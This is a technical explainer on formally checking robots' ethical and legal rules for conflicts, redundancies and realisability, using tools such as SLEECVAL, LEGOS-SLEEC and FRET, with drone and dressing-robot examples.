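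The number 13 is not special, since an alarm at any other point in that minute would have caused the same problem. As the first section noted, a drone that never sounds its alarm avoids this conflict. The check therefore finds situational conflicts but does not test realisability.

Another pair of rules in the paper leads to a timed deadlock. Both rules apply when the battery becomes critical. If a person is nearby and the temperature is 33 °C, one rule requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound the alarm. Neither response has a deadline, so time can pass, but each rule's process blocks the response that the other is waiting for.

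The second conflict arises because a process that is waiting for a response blocks every other event in its rule, even though a drone could both go home and sound its alarm. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the usual way to write specifications in CSP, in which a rule restricts only its own events, doesn't easily support checks for conflicts and redundancy. The last row of the table above shows one advantage of blocking other events. If the ban's process had allowed further alarms during the five minutes, the drone could have sounded its alarm repeatedly, and FDR would have found no deadlock.

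The strict reading can also produce false conflicts, such as one between the ban and the alarm rule without its fallback. The camera starts near a person, the alarm sounds, then the teleoperator restarts the camera while the person is still there. The alarm rule requires another alarm within two seconds, but `Wait(300)` lets only time pass, so it blocks a second alarm as well as the flight home. Applied literally, the published definitions make the two rules deadlock after two tocks, although the ban's English wording doesn't cover sounding the alarm again.

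### Repairing the battery rule and the ban

In FDR's counterexample the alarm sounds after the battery has become critical. One could therefore add a defeater that lifts the ban when the battery is low:

```
when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
unless not batteryCharged
```

The experts in the evaluation revised the ban to the same effect by adding `batteryCharged` to its trigger. This fixes the history in the table, but as the first section explained, it doesn't help if the battery becomes critical after the ban has started.

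The engineers can close this gap by setting the threshold for `batteryCharged` so that it is true only when the battery will take more than five minutes to become critical. Any ban that starts will then end before the battery rule applies. FDR would still report a conflict, because it treats the measure `batteryCharged` and the event `BatteryCritical` as unrelated. The analyst would have to add the connection as an assumption, for example as another process that blocks `BatteryCritical` while the ban is running.

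Changing a time window is simpler, but the only such change that works is removing the deadline from the battery rule. The drone can then wait for the ban to end before going home, though it may have to stay in the air for another five minutes with a critical battery, and FDR cannot be used to decide whether that is acceptable. One of the experts' own rules also requires `GoHome` after `BatteryCritical` with no deadline. Shortening the ban doesn't help, because an alarm in the last second of the minute would leave even a ten-second ban running at the deadline. Extending the deadline fails for the same reason.

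### How the checker finds a redundant rule

A rule is redundant if another rule already requires everything it does. For example, in the first draft of the drone's rules, one rule required an alarm when the camera starts near a person, with no deadline, and another required the same alarm within two seconds.

FDR detects this through *refinement*. Here, a process Q refines a process P if every trace of Q is also a trace of P. The rule without a deadline allows every trace that the two-second rule allows, so the two-second rule refines it. The rule without a deadline is therefore redundant, and the stakeholders can delete it. The reverse check fails. One counterexample is the trace `CameraStart`, `personNearby.true`, `tock`, `tock`, `tock`, which has one more `tock` than the two-second rule allows.

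The comparison covers only the events in the stricter rule, and the measures must have the same values in both traces. SLEECVAL checks a pair for redundancy only after it has found no conflict between the rules. A redundant rule does no harm while the robot runs, but it creates extra work for verification. Getir Yaman and colleagues note that it may help stakeholders understand the consequences of their rules.

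### The experts' rules

For the evaluation, Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts, whose backgrounds included law, ethics, psychology and engineering. The experts wrote 13 rules for the drone, first alone and then in joint sessions. The researchers added four sample rules and ran the checks on all 17. They repeated the exercise with an assistive dressing robot, combining 14 expert rules with seven of their own.

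| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |

Seventeen rules form 136 pairs, so the tool flagged more than a fifth of them. The share was this high in large part because the drone could do only a few things and most participants wrote similar rules for it. Some conflicts also came from differences in vocabulary. In the dressing robot's rules, several experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities, and the tool reported a conflict between the versions.

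The experts reviewed the flagged pairs in a session of about two hours and confirmed that all were real problems. For the drone, they removed five rules because of redundancies and two because of conflicts. They also merged or split other rules, reorganised defeaters, and made the names of events and measures consistent. This is good evidence that the reports were useful to the people who wrote the rules, but weaker evidence that the tool finds every problem. The team and the experts also searched by hand for problems the tool had missed, but the paper doesn't say whether they found any.

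FDR can also check a drone's design against the rules. Checking two rules took 14 seconds and showed that the design broke one of them.

### Time steps, measures and running times

Counting tocks causes rounding errors like those in the previous section. If the camera starts just after a tock, an alarm 2.9 seconds later comes after only two more tocks and counts as on time. The ban is also inexact. If the alarm sounds just before a tock, the drone can go home after little more than 299 seconds. Shorter time units reduce these errors but increase the number of states that FDR must explore.

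The number of states already grows quickly with the length of a time window. Each tock adds states, including those for the possible combinations of the measures' values, which in the implementation can change in every time unit. One of the experts' rules allows 24 hours for a test after the drone has fully charged, which is 86,400 tocks.

Getir Yaman and colleagues timed the conflict and redundancy checks only on the dressing robot's rules. They used sets of 5, 10, 15 and 21 rules and multiplied all the deadlines by two, four and eight. The 21 rules form 210 pairs, but only 49 share an event and need a check. With the original deadlines, checking a set for conflicts and redundancies took at most 2,300 seconds, or about 38 minutes, on a large server. With deadlines four times as long, it took up to 19,123 seconds, or more than five hours. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy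 check on the largest set did not finish within the six-hour limit. They don't report how many states FDR explored.

The running time of redundancy checks grew exponentially with the number of pairs, while that of conflict checks grew roughly linearly. A redundancy check tests for refinement by comparing two processes, whereas a conflict check looks for deadlock in only one.

A longer time unit would reduce the number of tocks needed for some pairs of rules. The battery rule and the ban have windows of one and five minutes, so a tock could stand for a minute, which would reduce 300 tocks to five. SLEECVAL did not yet do this in the 2025 version. The saving is much smaller when one rule has a short deadline. The ban still takes 150 tocks when it is checked with the two-second alarm rule.

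Measures need finite ranges too, and a poor choice can hide a fault. Getir Yaman and colleagues mention 0 to 35 as a possible range for whole-number measures, but the last defeater in one of the drone's rules applies above 35 °C. If an analyst used this range for the temperature, FDR would check the rule only up to 35 °C and would never examine the case that the defeater covers.

The formal definition of a conflict also misses some conflicts because it keeps each measure at its first value throughout a history. Suppose the ban applied only if a person was nearby when the alarm sounded, and the battery rule applied only when nobody was nearby. If a drone sounded its alarm near someone who then walked away just before the battery became critical, the two rules would conflict, but this cannot happen in a history where `personNearby` is constant. The implementation lets measures change, so it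 should be able to find this case, though it has to explore the extra states.

### Three rules that clash only together

SLEECVAL compares rules two at a time, but this still catches many conflicts that seem to need three rules. Suppose starting the camera requires an alarm within two seconds, an alarm requires the drone to go home within a minute, and starting the camera also forbids the drone to go home for five minutes. Any camera start will then break a rule. Checking only the last two rules finds a conflict, because FDR also checks histories in which the alarm sounds without the first rule requiring it and the camera starts a moment later.

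But some conflicts involve no conflicting pair. With an event `SendFootage` for sending video to the teleoperator, one can write:

```
R1  when BatteryCritical then SoundAlarm
    unless personNearby then GoHome

R2  when BatteryCritical then GoHome
    unless personNearby then SendFootage

R3  when BatteryCritical then SendFootage
    unless personNearby then SoundAlarm
```

Suppose the battery becomes critical when nobody is nearby. Each process waits for its own response and blocks the other response that its rule mentions:

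| Rule | Waits for | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | `SoundAlarm` | `GoHome` |
| R2 | `GoHome` | `SendFootage` |
| R3 | `SendFootage` | `SoundAlarm` |

With only R1 and R2, the drone can sound its alarm, because R2 doesn't mention the alarm. R1 then stops blocking `GoHome`, and the drone can go home. The other two pairs work the same way, so every pair is free of conflict under SLEECVAL's definition. With all three rules, at least one rule blocks each response, and only time can pass. The same happens when a person is nearby.

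Three rules can also clash jointly under the ordinary English reading, which would let the drone do all three things in the previous example. Suppose the drone must repeat its alarm within four minutes of each alarm, must not go home within five minutes of an alarm, and must eventually go home once its battery is critical. It can follow any two of these rules, but under all three it can never go home after its first alarm, because each new alarm extends the ban. If the translation used the ordinary reading, even a deadlock check on all three rules would miss this clash, since the drone can always sound another alarm.

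The 2025 journal version still checks rules in pairs, for practical reasons. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules rather than hundreds, and they argue that FDR can handle the checks because each one covers only two rules. The experts also liked seeing problems in pairs, since a large set of faults can be overwhelming. These are good reasons to start with pairs, but a set of rules with no conflicting pairs may still be inconsistent.

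*The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) is a tutorial on the wider method. It covers elicitation, validation of the rules and verification of designs, with a dressing robot as the example. Its abstract doesn't mention checking more than two rules at once, so it offers no evidence that the limitation is gone. Feng and colleagues instead translate rules into satisfiability queries, each of which can include any number of rules.

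## Finding faults in 233 rules for nine systems

Feng and colleagues built a method called N-Check on these satisfiability queries. It checks for conflicts and redundancies, as well as rules that keep a robot from doing its job and harms that the rules fail to prevent. They tested its tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, on 233 rules for nine systems, including a dressing robot and a system that looks for diseased trees.

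### Five kinds of fault

A rule has a *vacuous conflict* if nothing can trigger it without leading to a violation. Feng and colleagues give an example for the dressing robot:

```
Open   when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
       then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

Shut   when OpenCurtainRequest
       then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

When a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it must open them within 30 minutes but must not open them for 40 minutes. No trace that satisfies both rules contains such a request, so `Open` has a vacuous conflict. `Shut` does not, because a request from an underdressed user triggers only the ban, which the robot can obey.

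A rule has a *situational conflict* if some history has broken no rule so far, triggers the rule at its last moment, and has no continuation that satisfies every rule. The definition can also fix the future values of some measures that the robot doesn't control, such as whether the user is dressed, but it leaves all later events open. A vacuous conflict is the extreme case, in which every history that triggers the rule leads to a violation.

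A rule is *redundant* if removing it allows no new traces. If L(R) is the set of traces that satisfy every rule in R, then rule r is redundant when L(R without r) ⊆ L(R). In the section on time windows, one rule required signalling first and another required opening the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. Together they made `Open` redundant. Neither does so alone, so a tool that only compares pairs of rules would miss the redundancy. If the limit were 40 minutes instead of 20, `Open` would no longer be redundant.

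Rules are *over-restrictive* if no trace that satisfies them achieves a purpose that the stakeholders have stated. Suppose the robot should stay with a user for at least 30 minutes after a fall, under these rules:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 10 minutes
when SupportCalled then LeaveUser within 15 minutes
```

The robot must call for support by minute 10 and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it has to leave by minute 25. If the 15 minutes were changed to 21, the rules would pass the check, since the robot could call at minute 10 and leave at minute 31. But a robot that called immediately would still have to leave by minute 21. The check requires only one trace that achieves the purpose, so passing it is weak evidence that the robot will achieve it in practice.

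Rules are *insufficient* if they allow a concern, Feng and colleagues' term for a behaviour that the stakeholders want to prevent. For example, `Open` alone doesn't prevent the robot from opening the curtains while the user is underdressed. Its condition removes the duty to open them in that case, but the robot may still do so. Preventing this requires a separate ban, triggered by a request from an underdressed user.

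In later work on language models, Feng and colleagues recommend repairing conflicts first and redundancies last, because a conflict can distort the other results. When `Open` and `Shut` are both in the set, no permitted trace contains a request from a dressed user. Any other rule triggered by such a request then counts as redundant, whatever it requires, and any concern about such a request goes undetected.

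### The conflict at minute 11

The clearest example of a situational conflict in the N-Check paper uses two rules about the same curtains:

```
Support  when SupportCalled
         then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes

Delay    when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
         then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

The robot calls for support at minute 1, so the curtains must open by minute 41. They are still closed at minute 11, when a dressed user asks the robot to open them. `Delay` forbids opening them from minute 11 through minute 41, which leaves no time to satisfy `Support`. If the user had asked at minute 10, the ban would have ended with minute 40, and the robot could have opened the curtains at minute 41. A request at any time from minute 11 to minute 41 causes the conflict if the curtains have not opened since the call.

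It is difficult to find such cases with a solver that looks for one satisfying trace, because a conflict means that *every* continuation of a history fails. Feng and colleagues get around this by using a property of SLEEC time windows. A ban starts at its trigger and continues without gaps, so every ban in force already covers the present moment, and only its end matters. In the simplest case, a required response is *blocked* if a ban on the same event lasts at least until the response's deadline:

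- With the request at minute 11, the deadline is 1 + 40 = 41 and the ban ends at 11 + 30 = 41, so the response is blocked.
- With the request at minute 10, the ban ends at 10 + 30 = 40, so the response is not blocked.

If the rule has an "otherwise" clause, missing the deadline isn't yet a violation, and the rule is blocked only if its fallback is blocked too. The solver then needs to find just one history in which something triggers a rule that is already blocked.

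Every conflict found this way is real, but the method misses some. Suppose that at minute 0 the robot calls for support and the user asks to be dressed. The robot must open the curtains by minute 40, but another rule keeps them closed through minute 20. It must also start dressing the user within 20 minutes, and starting forbids it to open the curtains for the next 40. Whenever dressing starts, the new ban covers all the time left for opening the curtains. The conflict is therefore unavoidable from minute 0, but N-Check doesn't report it there because no ban in force at that moment lasts until minute 40. It would report a conflict later, when dressing starts, but wouldn't show how early the conflict became unavoidable. Feng and colleagues call these conflicts "transitive" and leave them to future work. If the tool reports no situational conflict for a rule, the rule may still have one.

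The check also doesn't test whether the robot could have avoided the conflict, for example by opening the curtains as soon as it called for support.

### One question for the other four faults

To rule out traces in which nothing happens, Feng and colleagues extended the SLEEC language with *facts*. A fact states that an event occurs, possibly under some condition, and that a certain response does or does not follow. Each of the other four checks then asks whether any trace satisfies both the rules and a fact:

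| Fault | Rules in the query | Fact | The fault is present if |
|---|---|---|---|
| vacuous conflict of rule r | all | r's trigger occurs | no trace exists |
| redundancy of rule r | all except r | r's trigger occurs and its response does not follow | no trace exists |
| over-restrictiveness | all | the robot achieves the purpose | no trace exists |
| insufficiency | all | the concern comes true | a trace exists |

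To check whether `Open` is redundant, for example, the tool leaves it out and adds the fact that a dressed user asks and the curtains stay closed for 30 minutes. The rules about signalling require the curtains to open within 20 minutes, so no trace satisfies both those rules and the added fact, and `Open` is redundant.

### Events as objects

To avoid unrolling the rules into separate conditions for each time step, N-Check uses first-order logic with relational objects, or FOL\*. In this logic, each event that happens is an object with its own time, and another kind of object records the values of the measures at a given time. `Open` becomes:

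For every request *q* made while `underDressed` is false, there is an opening *c* with *q*.time ≤ *c*.time ≤ *q*.time + 30.

The 30 minutes appear only as a number in an inequality. A 24-hour window would simply be a larger number. Nobody has to fix the length of the trace in advance either, because the solver chooses the times and adds events only when it needs them. For the vacuous conflict between `Open` and `Shut`, the search could go as follows:

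1. The fact requires a request from a dressed user at some time *T*. A trace with only this request breaks `Open`.
2. The search adds `Open`, which requires an opening between *T* and *T* + 30. A trace with the request and this opening breaks `Shut`.
3. The search adds `Shut`, which forbids every opening between *T* and *T* + 40. The required opening now has no possible time.

The search considered only two events, but it proved that no trace of any length satisfies the rules and the fact. Adding more events can't produce such a trace, because `Shut` applies to every opening.

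The search does not always finish. If two events each require the other to happen a few minutes later, no finite trace satisfies the rules, and the search could add events forever. The user can therefore limit the number of events. If the search reaches the limit, the solver reports only that it found no trace within the limit, which does not prove that none exists.

### The legal-compliance checker behind the tool

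The search comes from LEGOS, a program that Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2022) developed in *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* to check whether a system's requirements guarantee that it obeys a law. They wrote the requirements and the law in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends MTL with statements about data, such as "for every record". Satisfiability in this logic is undecidable in general, so the search needs a limit to ensure that it finishes.

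Their main example is a legal rule that nobody may access health information that is inaccurate or out of date. The data centre in the example has three requirements:

- Nobody can access a record until 15 days after its collection.
- Staff can update a value only if more than a week has passed since its last collection or update.
- Users can access only values that staff collected or updated within the past week.

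These seem to guarantee that users get current data, but LEGOS found a counterexample in which staff collect the same record again. For instance, they could collect it at hours 0, 300 and 310, with a different value each time. At hour 361, a user could then read the outdated value from hour 300 without breaking any requirement. A fourth requirement that forbids repeated collection fixes the problem. Any newer value must then come more than a week after the old one, by which time the old one is no longer accessible.

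In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues checked 18 properties of four systems, each at four sizes. The 72 runs produced 31 counterexamples, 36 proofs that no counterexample exists, and five cases with no counterexample within the limit. Each proof took less than four seconds, while finding a counterexample took between 0.04 seconds and 32 minutes. The slowest case involved deleting data at a cost that rises over time, so the user first had to take a long series of actions to afford it. Most of the 32 minutes went into making sure that the 29-action counterexample was the shortest. Without that guarantee, LEGOS found one of the same length in 14 seconds.

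### From a proof to a diagnosis

When a concern comes true, the tool can show stakeholders the trace in which it happens. The other three faults in the table above are harder to explain because the evidence for them is that no trace exists. LEGOS-SLEEC therefore gets a proof from the solver and uses it to find the parts of the rules that cause the problem. *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (Feng, Marsso and Chechik, 2024) presents the component that analyses these proofs.

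Each step of a proof records the earlier steps on which it depends. In the curtain example, the last step combines two incompatible statements, that the curtain opens between *T* and *T* + 30 and that it does not open between *T* and *T* + 40. The tool follows the dependencies back to the stakeholders' rules and highlights the parts that led to these statements, including the event `OpenCurtain` and both deadlines, so the stakeholders don't have to read the proof.

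Words that are not highlighted can also be informative. The Normative Requirements Repository's *CSI Cobot* page lists the rules for a factory robot that works next to people. One rule requires the robot to inform a human whenever someone prepares it for work. Another requires this only if humans are present. The proof that the narrower rule is redundant does not need the condition that humans are present, so that condition would not be highlighted. The stakeholders marked the narrower rule for deletion and drafted a replacement that requires the robot to "communicate" instead.

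For a situational conflict, the tool finds a history that leads to the conflict, turns it into facts, and then obtains a proof that no trace satisfies both these facts and the rules. The diagnosis shows the history and the highlighted rules together.

In the first version of the tool, the history included the value of every measure at every moment, which users found overwhelming. The version described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) shows only the measures that appear in the triggers or defeaters of the conflicting rules. This removed more than 80% of the values in a test with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four resolved a conflict faster with the new version, but each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also completed code automatically. On one of the two conflicts, the doctor was faster with the old version than either person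 who used the new one. The test therefore gives only weak evidence of how much time the new diagnosis saves.

### The rules of nine systems

An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the 233 rules. For each system, one or two technical people worked with one to four non-technical people. They reviewed the rules by hand, and then the developers of N-Check ran the tool and went through its reports with them. The results by type were:

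| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictive | Insufficient | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, a home-care robot | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ASPEN, for forest protection | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoCar, an autonomous car | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BSN, a health monitor | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DressAssist, a dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
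| CSI-Cobot, a factory robot | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| DAISY, for hospital triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DPA, a checker of data agreements | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD, a driver monitor | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |

The genuine faults in the table add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The abstract may count the six false alarms among the 38 cases of insufficiency, since 68 minus six is 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* gives 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules and doesn't explain the difference.

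The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the manual review had already removed them. Situational conflicts are harder to notice by hand. Each one involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three measures out of 20 to 33. ALMI had three, although it was the only system already in use.

More than half of the genuine faults were cases of insufficiency. This number depends on which concerns the stakeholders thought of, since the tool can't report a harm that nobody has described. All six false alarms were also cases of insufficiency. Each time, the solver correctly found a trace in which the concern came true, but the stakeholders decided they had described the concern too broadly. For example, they discussed whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect their health sensors.

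Analysing each system took about 20 to 50 seconds on a laptop. SLEECVAL needed up to 38 minutes on a large server for a different set of 21 rules for a dressing robot. The two tools check for different things, but much of the difference in time probably comes from SLEECVAL having to count every tock.

### What the repairs show

The stakeholders repaired most faults by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%). The Normative Requirements Repository's *AutoCar* page shows why the car needed so many additions. One original rule forbids the car to record people without their consent when the system becomes ready. Because the rule has no time window, N-Check applies the ban only at that instant. The tool therefore reported that the car could record people without consent while driving and while changing speed. To fix this, the stakeholders drafted a rule for driving and twelve more,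 each forbidding such recording at a different event, like slowing down or changing lanes.

These rules still don't cover every event. For instance, none of them applies when the car stops temporarily. A single rule could prevent all recording without consent:

```
when RecordPeople and not peopleConsentObtained
then not RecordPeople
```

But N-Check would report a vacuous conflict, because nothing can trigger this rule without breaking it. The stakeholders want this here, so a vacuous conflict is not always a mistake, but this notation has no way to mark an intentional one.

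Repairs can also cause new faults. Three of the four situational conflicts noted on the AutoCar page led the stakeholders to revise rules they had added earlier to address concerns. For example, they first forbade the car to turn off its sensors when the user turns the system on, and later made an exception for a user who has turned the system off. Some of the four conflicts may therefore not have existed in the original rules, so an analyst should rerun the checks after each repair.

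### How strong the evidence is

Feng and colleagues didn't compare how many faults N-Check and earlier tools find, because the tools define faults differently. For example, the three battery rules at the end of the previous section conflict in SLEECVAL. They don't conflict in N-Check, because there a rule forbids only what it explicitly bans and the drone can perform all the required responses at once. The researchers compared N-Check directly only with AutoCheck, a 2023 tool from many of the same people, and AutoCheck confirmed that the nine sets of rules had no vacuous conflicts.

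The people who wrote the rules and judged the reports were co-authors of the paper, although they had no part in developing the method. They found the diagnoses helpful, but no control group debugged the same rules without the tool. The study also had no independent list of faults, so the number the tool missed is unknown. The number of faults might have been higher without the manual review. The stakeholders said they would rather have skipped that review, which would have saved at least 10 hours.

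### Related names and language models

A solver treats the names of events and measures as unrelated unless someone states a connection. Feng and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rules:

```
when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications
when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning
```

A person can see that a robot cannot usefully mute its notifications and send a warning at the same time. The existing tools found no conflict because they treat them as two different events.

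The solution in this 2024 work is to ask a large language model for such connections. The model uses descriptions of what the robot can do to suggest, for example, that two events cannot happen together, one event must come before another, or one measure implies another. GPT-4 identified that muting notifications contradicts sending a warning. A separate program then removes suggestions that are logically inconsistent with each other, and the stakeholders review the rest before the solver uses them.

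The human review is essential because a suggested connection can be consistent with all the others and still be false. Each connection that the solver accepts excludes some traces, so a false one can create a spurious conflict, or hide a real concern by excluding the trace in which the concern comes true.

The paper's relations would not solve every such problem. In the previous section, the drone's engineers needed to state that a charged battery cannot become critical within five minutes. One of the relations can express that an event is impossible while a measure is true, but not that it remains impossible for the next five minutes.

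Language models can also explain faults after a checker has found them. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu built a tool that does this for SLEECVAL (*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, 2025). The model receives the counterexample, the rules and a description of the robot, then explains the situation in ordinary language and suggests two repairs.

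Kleijwegt and colleagues tested the tool with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, using two sets of four rules with deliberate faults and a limit of 25 minutes. With the tool, the groups fixed all four rules in each set, taking 12.5 minutes for one and 25 for the other. Without it, they fixed only two of the four in each set within the limit. The result is promising, but it comes from only two groups, and participants reported syntax problems. A repair can also cause new conflicts, whether a person or a language model suggests it, so the checker has to run again after each change.

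## Whether a robot can always keep its rules: requirements for assisted dressing

A realisability check determines whether some implementation would always comply with the requirements, whatever its surroundings do (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021, *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*). Unlike the conflict checks in SLEECVAL and LEGOS-SLEEC, it tests whether the robot could have avoided a conflict.

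### A game against the surroundings

Realisability can be pictured as a game between the robot and its surroundings. At each step, the surroundings determine the *inputs*, such as whether the user falls or asks for something. The robot then chooses its *outputs*, which are the actions it takes. The inputs and outputs at successive steps form a timed trace. A *strategy* determines the robot's outputs from all the inputs so far. The rules are realisable if the robot has a strategy that satisfies every rule for every possible sequence of inputs.

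In a satisfiability check there is no opponent, because whoever looks for a trace can pick the inputs as well as the outputs.

A third property, *real-time consistency*, requires that every finite history that has broken no rule can continue forever without breaking one, which means the rules have no situational conflicts. Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) describe a system that must respond 3 to 4 time units after each request. It must also stay silent for 3 units, starting 5 units after a repair signal. If a request arrives 3 units after the signal, the response is due during the silence, so the system will break a requirement although it has not broken one yet. Adding a requirement that no request arrives during maintenance makes the set consistent.

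A program can find such histories by searching for a moment when no rule is broken but every possible next step breaks one. This is sufficient because every unavoidable violation has a last moment before it happens. Large sets of requirements take too long to check at once, so Jéron and colleagues start with two and check whether any history that leads to a conflict also breaks another requirement. If it does, they add that requirement and search again. In one experiment, this method found an inconsistency in 21 seconds, while a less computationally demanding check that focuses on risky situations for two requirements at a time found none.

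### Three rules that the robot cannot always keep

These rules are based on ones from the previous section, but `Delay` now applies to every request:

```
Delay    when OpenCurtainRequest
         then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

Fall     when UserFallen
         then SupportCalled within 10 minutes

Support  when SupportCalled
         then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

The surroundings control the requests and falls, and the robot controls the calls and the curtains. Time advances in whole minutes, and a ban includes its last minute. The surroundings can defeat the robot with three moves:

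| Minute | Input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `OpenCurtainRequest` | no opening through minute 30 |
| 1 | `UserFallen` | the robot must call by minute 11 |
| 30 | `OpenCurtainRequest` | no opening through minute 60 |

The robot can only choose when to call. If it calls at minute 1, it must open the curtains by minute 41, and if it waits until minute 11, it must open them by minute 51. But it may not open them before minute 61, so it will break a rule whatever it does.

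The conflict arises only when all three rules are present. Without `Fall`, the robot could never call. Without `Support`, it could leave the curtains closed, and without `Delay`, it could call and open them at once. A realisability check on each pair of rules would therefore find no conflict.

The rules can also reward a robot for delaying an emergency call. Suppose the second request comes at minute 20 instead, so the ban lasts through minute 50. A robot that called at minute 1 must open the curtains by minute 41, so it cannot keep every rule. A robot that left the user on the floor until minute 11 before calling can open them at minute 51 and keep every rule.

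### What an assumption buys and costs

If requests are always at least 60 minutes apart, the robot can keep its rules. It calls for support as soon as the user falls, and it opens the curtains at once if no ban is in force, or otherwise in the first minute after the ban ends.

This strategy follows `Fall` and `Delay`. For `Support`, suppose the user falls at minute *f*, so the deadline for opening the curtains is *f* + 40. If a ban is in force, it started with a request at some minute *r*, no later than *f*, and lasts through minute *r* + 30. The next request cannot come before *r* + 60, so the robot can open the curtains at *r* + 31, at least nine minutes before the deadline. If the user falls several times during one ban, the same opening satisfies `Support` for every call.

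The argument only requires minute *r* + 31 to be free, so it would be enough to assume that requests come at least 32 minutes apart. If they could come every 31 minutes, each ban would start in the minute after the last one ended. The assumed 60-minute gap is therefore almost twice as long as necessary, and a weaker assumption would be better because it is more likely to hold.

Neither version is very safe here, because someone whose curtains stay closed for half an hour after a request may well ask again. The guarantee would then no longer apply. The engineers could make the assumption true by programming the robot to ignore repeated requests, but that would change the rule the stakeholders agreed on, since a repeated request would no longer start a new 30-minute delay.

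An assumption should also be about something the robot cannot influence. The robot has to keep its rules only while the assumption holds, so if it could prompt the user to ask again too soon, it could make the assumption false and no longer have to keep any of them.

Changing `Delay` removes the need to assume how often people ask. The stakeholders could add "unless emergency", where the measure `emergency` is true from a fall until the curtains next open. No new ban can then start after the fall, and any ban already in force ends by minute *f* + 30. A robot that calls at once can always open the curtains by minute *f* + 31. However, the user loses the delay after a fall, and the analyst must specify in the checker's input that `UserFallen` makes `emergency` true.

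### Why neither property implies the other

With the 60-minute assumption, the three rules are realisable but still not real-time consistent. Suppose the robot calls for support at minute 1 and leaves the curtains closed, and the user makes a first request at minute 11. The ban lasts through minute 41, which is also the deadline for opening the curtains. Nobody has broken a rule or the assumption yet, but the robot will have to break a rule. The winning strategy avoids this situation by opening the curtains at minute 1.

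For the reverse case, keep `Fall` and replace the other two rules with this one:

```
Carer    when SupportCalled
         then CarerArrives within 20 minutes
```

The two rules are real-time consistent because any history that has not broken them can continue without breaking them, as the carer can still arrive in time. But they are not realisable, because if the user falls, the robot must call and cannot make the carer come. The mistake is to include the carer's duty to arrive in time among the robot's rules.

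| Rules | Satisfiable with every trigger occurring | Real-time consistent | Realisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Delay`, `Fall` and `Support` | yes | no | no |
| the same rules, with requests at least 60 minutes apart | yes | no | yes |
| `Fall` and `Carer` | yes | yes | no |

Jéron and colleagues place real-time consistency between satisfiability and the game based on the form of the definitions. Real-time consistency requires that for every history that has not yet broken a rule, there is a continuation that breaks none, while the game alternates between "for every input" and "there is an output" at each step. The table shows that this ordering does not reflect logical strength.

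### Solving the game backwards

A program can solve such a game by collecting the positions from which the robot loses, beginning with the most obvious ones. For `Delay`, `Fall` and `Support` without the assumption, the reasoning goes like this:

- If the robot has to open the curtains during a ban, it loses, because the surroundings can repeat the request before each ban ends.
- If the robot has to call for support during a ban, it also loses. The call will oblige it to open the curtains, and the surroundings can keep the ban going until then.
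- If a ban is in force and the robot has no other duty, it loses because the user may fall.
- If no ban is in force and the robot has no duties, it loses because the user may make a request and then fall.

The last position is the starting position, so the rules are unrealisable. If the program finishes collecting the losing positions and the starting position is not among them, the robot can win by always choosing an action that avoids the losing positions. Under the 60-minute assumption, the surroundings cannot renew a ban in time, so the first step of the argument fails.

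### NASA's requirements tool

NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) includes a realisability check. Users write requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English, and FRET translates them into temporal logic. Researchers have also extended FRET to SLEEC rules.

Writing the logic directly is error-prone even for people who know it. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked such people to formalise requirements. One requirement was that a car should exceed a speed of 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stay above it for 20 seconds. Someone with a background in logic answered

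eventually[0, 30] (speed > 100 implies always[0, 20] speed > 100).

This formula is true however the car behaves. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its condition is false. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, then it is above 100 for the 20 seconds after the start. The formula would pass a realisability check even though it requires nothing, so passing the check doesn't show that a requirement is useful.

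In FRETISH, a deadline for opening the curtains could read:

```
Upon curtain_request Robot shall within 30 minutes
satisfy curtain_open
```

The requirement has a condition, a component (the robot), the word "shall", a timing and a response. The writer can also add a scope, such as a mode of operation in which the requirement applies, and a probability. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory.

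A rule with "upon" applies when its condition becomes true, or if it is true at the start, while a rule with "whenever" applies at every step at which the condition is true. Suppose a user lies on the floor from minute 0 to minute 20 and the robot must call for support within 10 minutes. One call is enough under "upon", but "whenever" starts a new deadline every minute, so the robot has to call at least twice.

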